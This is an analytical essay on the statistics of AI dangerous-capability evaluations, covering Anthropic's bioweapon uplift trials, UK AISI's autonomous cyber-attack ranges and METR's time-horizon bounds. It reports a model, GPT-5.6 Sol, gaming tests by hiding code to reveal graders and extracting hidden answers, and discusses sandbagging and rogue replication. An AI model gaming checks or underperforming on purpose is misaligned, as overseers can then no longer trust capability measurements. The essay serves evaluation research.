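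Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the ASL-4 threshold, but that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would have liked. It said the model was approaching or passing the levels at which Anthropic's tests could rule out a dangerous capability. It also said it had a limited understanding of state weapons programmes, partly because it lacked access to restricted information, so it could not easily tell how much real risk a test score implied.

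### A cut-off that moved

In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the cut-off of 4.5 critical failures with 1.8, which is much harder for a model to reach. It said that, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it thought the new figure better represented the obstacles people face in turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. It did not mention the cut-off of 2 for the ratio or report a ratio for this trial.

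There is a reasonable argument for the change. Suppose that each of the 18 possible failures occurs independently and with the same probability. With an average of m failures, the chance that a protocol has none is

(1 − m/18)^18

If critical failures were independent, about one protocol in 180 would have none at an average of 4.5 per protocol, and about one in seven at an average of 1.8. The old cut-off was an early warning, while the new one is close to the point where some experts would regularly produce protocols without a critical failure. Failures are probably not independent, because a skilled participant avoids many of them at once, so protocols without any would be more common than these estimates.

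Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, on the safe side of both cut-offs, but the change mattered for the next model. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, reports that people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures and that nobody produced a complete protocol. That average would have narrowly crossed the November 2025 cut-off of 4.5 but is far from the new one of 1.8. Anthropic moved the cut-off before it published this result, but a developer that revises its own warning level just before a model reaches it invites suspicion. Reporting results against both cut-offs would help.

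The trials cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of how long participants had. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to experts than Opus 4.5, but participants using Opus 4.6 had three days instead of four, and Anthropic acknowledged that this may explain some of the difference. Across Opus 4, 4.6 and 4.5, more time always went with higher scores and fewer failures.

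The Opus 4.6 card also lowers Opus 4.5's score from 0.668 to 0.61, and its critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explanation. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to about 1.8. The change in score is almost six times the gap that had separated Opus 4.5 from the cut-off.

In a second trial of Opus 4.6, twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had preregistered a different kind of criterion for this trial, which was a significant difference between the groups, with at least some participants fully succeeding. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

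Because the criterion requires both conditions, a model can double people's scores without meeting it. The requirement for full success is also a weak test with about ten people using the model. If the model enabled 15% of such experts to succeed, a group of ten would contain no successes about one time in five. Anthropic reported no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With groups of ten, the comparison has 80% power only for a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so this result is little evidence that the two models were equally helpful.

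### Weighing several tests together

Anthropic wrote that a complete weapons pathway is too complex to assess with one test, so it combines human trials with expert red-teaming, knowledge questions and tasks that the model performs alone. It distinguishes rule-out tests, in which a poor result shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, in which a good result suggests that the model has crossed it. If a model passes the limit of a rule-out test, the test can no longer provide reassurance, but the result does not show that the model is dangerous.

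The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the rule-in level of 0.8, and 0.72 on another. Expert red-teamers found substantially more risk in some parts of the pathway. But the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, against a threshold of 27, and failed to complete a test of evading DNA screening. Anthropic later described the ASL-3 decision as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people who have basic scientific training.

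Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article on the Opus 4 release, examines whether the evaluations supported that decision. The answer depends on whether a model is presumed safe or dangerous. Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. The interval around 2.53 supports that claim, though the tests did not prove the model dangerous.

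How a developer combines its tests matters as much as the cut-offs. Suppose five independent tests each miss a dangerous model half the time. A developer that adds safeguards after any one positive result will miss the model about 3% of the time, while one that waits for all five will miss it about 97% of the time. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer instead weigh the evidence as a whole, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Anthropic's tests also aren't independent, since Deloitte graded the May 2025 trial, supplied red-teamers and wrote the questions about biological weapons.

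By the time of Opus 4.6, the automated tests for ASL-4 were largely uninformative because the model scored too well on them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on human trials and expert red-teaming, so the small size of those trials mattered more.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that when a model passes every quantitative test for a property, its developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. He still thought that releasing Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards was correct, but doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for later models.

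Anthropic continued to use human trials with Mythos Preview. In one, built around a catastrophic biological scenario, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. *CB Threat Models*, from the same online summary, gives the model's inability to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones as one reason Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

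*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of a later model, agreed with Anthropic that this model probably had not crossed the same threshold. But it objected that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also criticised Anthropic for not asking a third party to check its biological and chemical risk assessment before release, as it had done for other risks. An outside reviewer of the planning trials could start with the individual scores, which would show what the ± figures mean and how far each interval extends beyond its cut-off.

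## No successes in a few runs: UK AISI's simulated network attack

Anthropic's planning trials measure how much a model helps people. For hacking, evaluators also test whether a model can do the work alone, and the evidence that it can't is usually a series of failed attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, runs these tests on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

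One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without help, usually with a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

Before April 2026, no model had finished. Then, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, as AISI reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

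### What ten failures leave open

Suppose that a model finishes with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failures, the bound is about 26%, because any higher success rate would produce ten failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

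The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For ten failures this gives 30%, which is a little too high, but the approximation improves as n grows. To exclude a success rate of 5%, an evaluator needs 59 runs with no successes.

AISI ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with the full budget. Four earlier models had only five runs at that budget. The table shows these results and those for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI (2026) published the results in July.

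| Model | Runs finished | Average steps | Success rates left open (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 5 each | | 0% to 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | | 0% to 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0% to 26% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | | 26% to 88% |
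| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Best released model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | | 35% to 93% |

For models with some successes, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which a result at least this high would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a result at least this low would occur 2.5% of the time. For models with no successes, the lower end is zero, and the upper end is the rate at which a model would have no successes 5% of the time.

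These intervals overlap a lot. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, but its 3 successes in 10 runs are not significantly better than Opus 4.6's 0 in 10 (p ≈ 0.21 with Fisher's exact test). If Opus 4.6 had a true success rate of 10%, it would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time.

The earlier models together had no successes in 40 runs at the full budget, so the upper bound on their average success rate is about 7%. This pooled bound is less useful than it seems, because the average includes weaker models and an evaluator usually wants to know about the strongest one.

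### Retries

A success rate of 10% sounds low, but an attacker can run the model again. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

which researchers call pass@k. At 10% per attempt, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The table uses that price.

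| True success rate | Chance that ten test runs all fail | Attempts for a 90% chance of one success | Cost of those attempts | Failures needed to exclude the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 11 | $935 | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 22 | $1,870 | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 45 | $3,825 | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 230 | $19,550 | 299 |

To exclude a given success rate, an evaluator always needs about 1.3 times as many runs as an attacker would need for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once at that rate. An evaluator who makes fewer attempts than an attacker could make therefore cannot offer much reassurance.

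After n failed runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). If the attacker has as many attempts as the evaluator had, the bound is 95%. Lowering it to 10% takes about 28 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with ten attempts, that is about 285 runs, or $24,000 at Opus prices.

The floor effect is therefore much easier to overcome here than in Active Site's laboratory trial, because the evaluator can run the test again instead of recruiting hundreds more people. But evaluators may not have time for long runs before a release.

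An attacker may not get unlimited retries. The Last Ones has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a well-defended network a failed attempt might expose the attacker and lead the owner to close the entry point.

The retry formula can also be wrong if the 10% is an average over different networks. Suppose a model always defeats one network in ten and never defeats the others. The chance of at least one success would be only 10% for 22 attempts on one randomly chosen network, but about 90% for one attempt on each of 22 randomly chosen networks. For this reason, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages the results.

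### The same budget, tools and version

The upper bound applies only to the conditions of the test, the most important of which is the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that no model had finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI had tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, ten times each with only 10 million. Those runs could not distinguish a weak model from a strong one, because even Mythos Preview would presumably have failed all ten.

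An evaluator with a billion tokens could make ten runs of 100 million tokens or 100 runs of 10 million. If every run failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 26% for the ten long runs and 3% for the 100 short ones. But the 3% would apply only to runs of 10 million tokens, a length at which no model has ever succeeded. Ten short attempts would also be a poor substitute for one long attempt for an attacker.

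McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found a similar pattern in software engineering and mathematics. Splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes. They recommend reporting capability as a function of the compute a model is allowed to use. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) combines the number and length of attempts in one measure, the chance of at least one success in k attempts of at most T rounds each.

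A model that fails on a small token budget may succeed on a larger one. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and about 8% of tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. An evaluator could exclude a 5% rate with 59 failures at the smaller budget and still learn little about the success rate at the larger one. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

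The bound also assumes that nobody will find better prompts or tools. AISI's tests use fairly simple software to connect the model to its tools, and the institute expects that better software or a person steering the model could improve results.

A null result may also not hold for a newer version of the same model. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary office-network parts of the range. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

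Finally, the runs have to be independent. If a fault in the simulated network blocked every run at the same point, 59 failures would carry no more information than one.

### Counting steps

None of the models that AISI tested before April 2026 completed the whole attack, so completions alone could not rank them. AISI therefore also counted how many of the 32 steps each run completed, and plotted the average against tokens used, with the range from the worst run to the best.

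The average number of steps completed rose well before any model finished the attack. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed about as many steps as the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which averaged 11. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. If the standard deviation between runs were 6 steps, the difference between 16 and 22 would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), although the difference between finishing 0 of 10 runs and 3 of 10 was not.

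Turning a step count into a success rate is harder. The simplest approach is to assume that every step has the same chance q of success and that a run ends at its first failure. The average number of completed steps is then q + q² + … + q^32, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps is q^32. The table compares this prediction with the results.

| Model | Average steps | Predicted chance of finishing | Runs finished |
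|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The prediction is too high every time. Each gap alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that some steps are much harder than others, or that models run out of tokens before the end. Step counts are therefore better for comparing models and noticing progress than for predicting success rates.

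Even so, Opus 4.6's zero successes look less reassuring because Kimi K3 averaged only one more step than Opus 4.6 and finished once. It would not be surprising if Opus 4.6 could finish in about one run in ten.

AISI also cautions that the counts do not show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going. The distinction matters for safety because an attacker with some expertise could more easily help a model past one hard step than supervise the whole attack.

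### Estimating rare successes from few runs

Standard software can make a series of failed runs look like a precise result. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when no run succeeds, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, even though the true success rate may be higher than zero. An evaluator who reports "0% ± 0%" is using a formula that breaks down for the result that matters most when claiming that a capability is absent.

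Many evaluators run too few attempts for any formula to give a useful upper bound. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that studies of AI agents too often rely on a single run and rarely report how many runs they used. After one failure, the upper bound on the success rate is 95%.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* presents a method for predicting the chance of at least one success in 10 to 1,000 attempts, averaged over a set of problems, from one to 100 attempts per problem. A single cyber range with no successes would give such a method much less to extrapolate from.

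As in Active Site's trial, a Bayesian upper bound depends on the prior. With a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible, ten failures give an upper bound of 24%, close to the 26% from the ordinary formula. A sceptical prior equivalent to about 20 earlier failures lowers the bound to about 10%. Whether that prior is reasonable depends on whether the earlier evidence came from a comparable model with a comparable budget.

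AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool for deciding, during an evaluation, how many runs each task needs. It continues running a task while uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise or stable. A crude version of this rule would be dangerous here, because three failures in a row can look like a stable estimate of zero. The paper on the method, *Knowing When to Stop*, describes it as more cautious for weak models, for which rare successes matter most. In tests on nine settings, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and reached equivalent overall conclusions. Evaluators could use the saved runs for more attempts at the hardest tasks.

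### A harder range

By the autumn of 2026, AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, because several models could finish The Last Ones. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

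In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The upper bound from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures applied only to that model, and no number of failed runs could have shown what the next model would do.

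The formula for zero successes also works in reverse. If a model succeeds in all n attempts, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/n), or about 78% for 12 attempts. This bound has the same limits as the upper one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of AISI's caveats: the models ran without safeguards, the range had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and said the models' real capabilities probably exceed what it reported.

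For GPT-6 Astra, the bound also depends on why some runs were incomplete. Leaving out runs that stopped because of technical faults is reasonable, but runs that stopped because the model was too slow should count as failures at that budget. The same distinction applies when evaluators report a row of failures, so runs that crashed for unrelated reasons should not be counted in the formula's n.

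## METR's upper bounds on how long a task AI can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, uses a large set of tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete on its own. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled human would need. METR has used these estimates to argue that particular models could not yet automate AI research or keep themselves running outside human control. The argument depends on the upper end of the interval around each estimate. For GPT-5 in August 2025, that was four and a half hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, one way of analysing the data put it at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

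### The 50% time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a human seconds, and none takes longer than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

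p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run, since models are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

To get a 95% interval, METR resamples its data. It draws families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Most of the width comes from the choice of tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of this uncertainty, so a comparison between them is more precise than their overlapping intervals suggest.

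An upper bound on the 50% horizon does not limit how long a task the model might sometimes finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the model would complete a 20-hour task about one time in six.

### Ruling out automated research

In August 2025, OpenAI published METR's conclusions about GPT-5 in the model's system card. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. It judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to be capable of "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and defends the resources it needs to run without human control. It expected both conclusions to still hold after another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

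The system card gives the level of concern as a tenfold speed-up, which cannot be compared directly with 4 hours 30 minutes. METR connected the two by judgement, describing GPT-5's abilities as on trend and far from sufficient for these risks. It also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed because of real limits on its ability, so the suite still contained work too hard for it.

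METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Because the risks could arise inside a company before release, METR also set a numerical upper bound on what OpenAI might build over the following six months. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and a range of plausible current horizons, then projected each pair forward. It added 60 days of growth in case OpenAI was already using an equally capable model internally. The upper bound for each future date was the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

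METR thought that most reasonable versions of this projection would stay below 20 hours, and that 20 hours was still too short for either danger. It argued that a tenfold speed-up would require almost full automation, because reviewing and correcting a model's code often takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while people tried to stop it.

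This is close to a one-sided margin test. METR started from an unfavourable assumption about growth and checked that the result was still below a level it considered safe. But the report does not give the task length at which METR would start to worry, so 20 hours is only a lower limit on the margin. The projection also assumed no sudden breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and METR said it could not rule these out.

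The result was sensitive to how METR treated a few runs and tasks. METR counted 14 of 385 attempts as failures because they had succeeded by cheating. Counting them as successes would have raised the upper end of the interval from about 6 hours to 10. Also removing seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 17.4 hours, with an estimate of 5 hours 15 minutes. METR called this far from concerning. However, its projection had multiplied the upper end of the current interval by about 2.3, and applying the same factor to 17.4 hours gives a worst case of about 40 hours.

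METR also tested the model on two projects that it thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, but its true success rate on either one could still be as high as 45%.

An upper bound also assumes that the model was trying. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR used another AI model to check 789 of GPT-5's runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, although GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. METR thought that models of that period could not deceive convincingly. For both models, it also relied on statements from OpenAI, such as that the company had not suppressed relevant abilities. The November report noted that METR had not verified these statements.

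### The same model on new tasks

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January. On the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes (68 to 281) to 214 minutes (117 to 480), although the model had not changed. The upper end of the interval rose by a factor of 1.7, more than the factor of 1.5 that METR had allowed for in August as the improvement from o3 to GPT-5.

The old interval contains the new estimate of 214 minutes. But if the worst-case projection from November had risen by 55%, as GPT-5's estimate did, it would have reached nearly 21 hours instead of 13. Estimates for the other recent models changed less, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%.

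The results for Opus 4.5 show why METR needed more long tasks. On the old suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the model's estimated horizon was 289 minutes (just under five hours), but the upper bound was 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours), so METR could no longer show that the horizon was below 20 hours. On the new suite, which had 31 such tasks, the estimate rose to 320 minutes, but the upper bound fell to 729 minutes (about 12 hours). Like extra participants in a trial, the extra tasks let METR rule out more possible values.

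### Why the upper end widens

When a model fails most of the longest tasks, its success rate crosses 50% within the range of task lengths METR has tested. When it completes most of them, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, and small differences in success then lead to very different estimates of the model's time horizon.

Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the curve runs through that point and the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks.

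| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 65% | 18 hours |
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |

The suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the top and bottom rows differ by fewer than five tasks. For a weaker model that completes 60% of one-hour tasks, the same 15-point rise on eight-hour tasks, from 20% to 35%, would increase the horizon only from 1.6 to 2.3 hours.

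The uncertainty is also lopsided, because a model's successes limit how low its horizon can plausibly be, but only its failures on long tasks limit how high. If a resample leaves out the few hard tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve becomes almost flat and the estimated horizon can be very long. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If METR resampled the tasks one at a time, about one resample in eight would draw from those five at most twice.

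Failures on very easy tasks also raise the upper end. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a minute, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

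### The correction of March 2026

In the same post, METR explains a mistake it had just fixed. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, a common technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This inflated the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Even if the full 20% applied to GPT-5, the upper end of its interval would fall only from 8 hours to about 6.4.

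Most of METR's other checks also lowered its estimates. Fitting other, equally reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. Of the 31 longest tasks, 26 rely on expert guesses. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' estimated horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

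These errors are in the safer direction for a claim that a capability is absent, because they make the strongest models look more capable than they are. They do not help with the upper bound when there are hardly any long tasks to constrain it.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The interval still supports a lower bound because it excludes horizons under eight hours. But its upper end is almost three times the 20 hours that METR had considered safe, so the argument that worked for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no longer applied.

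A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can do depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs.

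| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.25 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 | up to 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | 160 |
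| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | | |

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. This is a reasonable way to score a test, but it assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

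Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Counting the runs as successes assumes that the model could have done all of those tasks honestly, which is probably too generous. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Someone trying to show that a model lacks a capability should treat doubtful runs in the way that makes this hardest to show. Doing so raised the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of about 1.4, which was not enough to change METR's conclusion. It raises the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20, far beyond the length of any task in the suite, so the time horizon gave no useful upper bound for that model.

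### METR's remaining grounds

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The conclusion may well be right, but its basis differs from that of the conclusion about GPT-5. In 2025, METR measured GPT-5, found that it was on trend and compared the result with a level of concern. In June 2026, METR assumed that the trend had held, although one purpose of measuring was to check for a break in the trend. The other evidence came from the developer. The reasoning also requires that the best existing models could not automate AI research, which METR could not establish with a task suite that those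 models had nearly exhausted. Repeating this argument for each new model would also have the "boiling frog" problem that affects uplift trials.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR wrote that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It said readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

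The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR also looked for signs of automation inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), with human researchers still in control.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

In January, one of the original study's main authors warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the horizon measurements. The tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers, while real work often depends on years of background knowledge and on other people. METR compares a two-hour task with what a new hire could do in two hours.

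These differences make an upper bound safer if models do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. METR made this argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with some evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with early-2025 AI tools, when the best models had horizons of about an hour. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

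Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work, and that the gap is growing. He is criticising forecasts that extend METR's chart towards superintelligence. If he is right, his argument also supports METR's judgement that these models could not automate research.

A horizon is less useful for ruling out success on one particular dangerous task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore complete a specific ten-hour task every time.

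Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often a model got the same result on all its attempts at a task in METR's data. This happened 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every attempt were independent and the standard curve were right.

The two statisticians also replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. They found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken is a weak predictor of how hard the task is for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For some models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, the statisticians' estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Resampling measures how much the estimate would vary with different tasks, but it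 cannot detect that the curve has the wrong shape.

They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the same relationship between human time and difficulty beyond 30 hours. If difficulty again rises little with task length in that range, a model that can do 40-hour tasks might soon do 200-hour ones, and an upper bound based on the current curve would be too low.

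### Longer tasks

METR (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

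Longer tasks should let METR set tighter upper bounds, as they did for Opus 4.5. They are expensive to calibrate, though, because someone has to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the method can easily go beyond 30 hours.

METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, which may be a better test of whether a model could run a research programme. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. How strongly the first result supports a limit on what models can do depends on how many designs METR's staff scored and whether the models had a serious chance to improve them.

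## How system cards word claims that a capability is absent

METR publishes an interval with most of its estimates, so readers can see how uncertain those estimates are. Developers, by contrast, often use a sentence or two of prose to state in a system card that a model lacks a dangerous capability. These statements take five main forms, which differ in what the developer assumed before seeing the data.

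| Form | What the developer presumes | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | The model gives no help | Every effect inside the confidence interval, including large ones if the study was small |
| Below a threshold | Depends on whether the developer compares the estimate or its upper bound with the threshold | If it compares only the estimate, a model exactly at the threshold passes about half the time |
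| Cannot rule out | The model may be dangerous | How likely the danger is |
| Ruled out | The model is dangerous until the data reject this | What would happen under other conditions, such as a larger budget |
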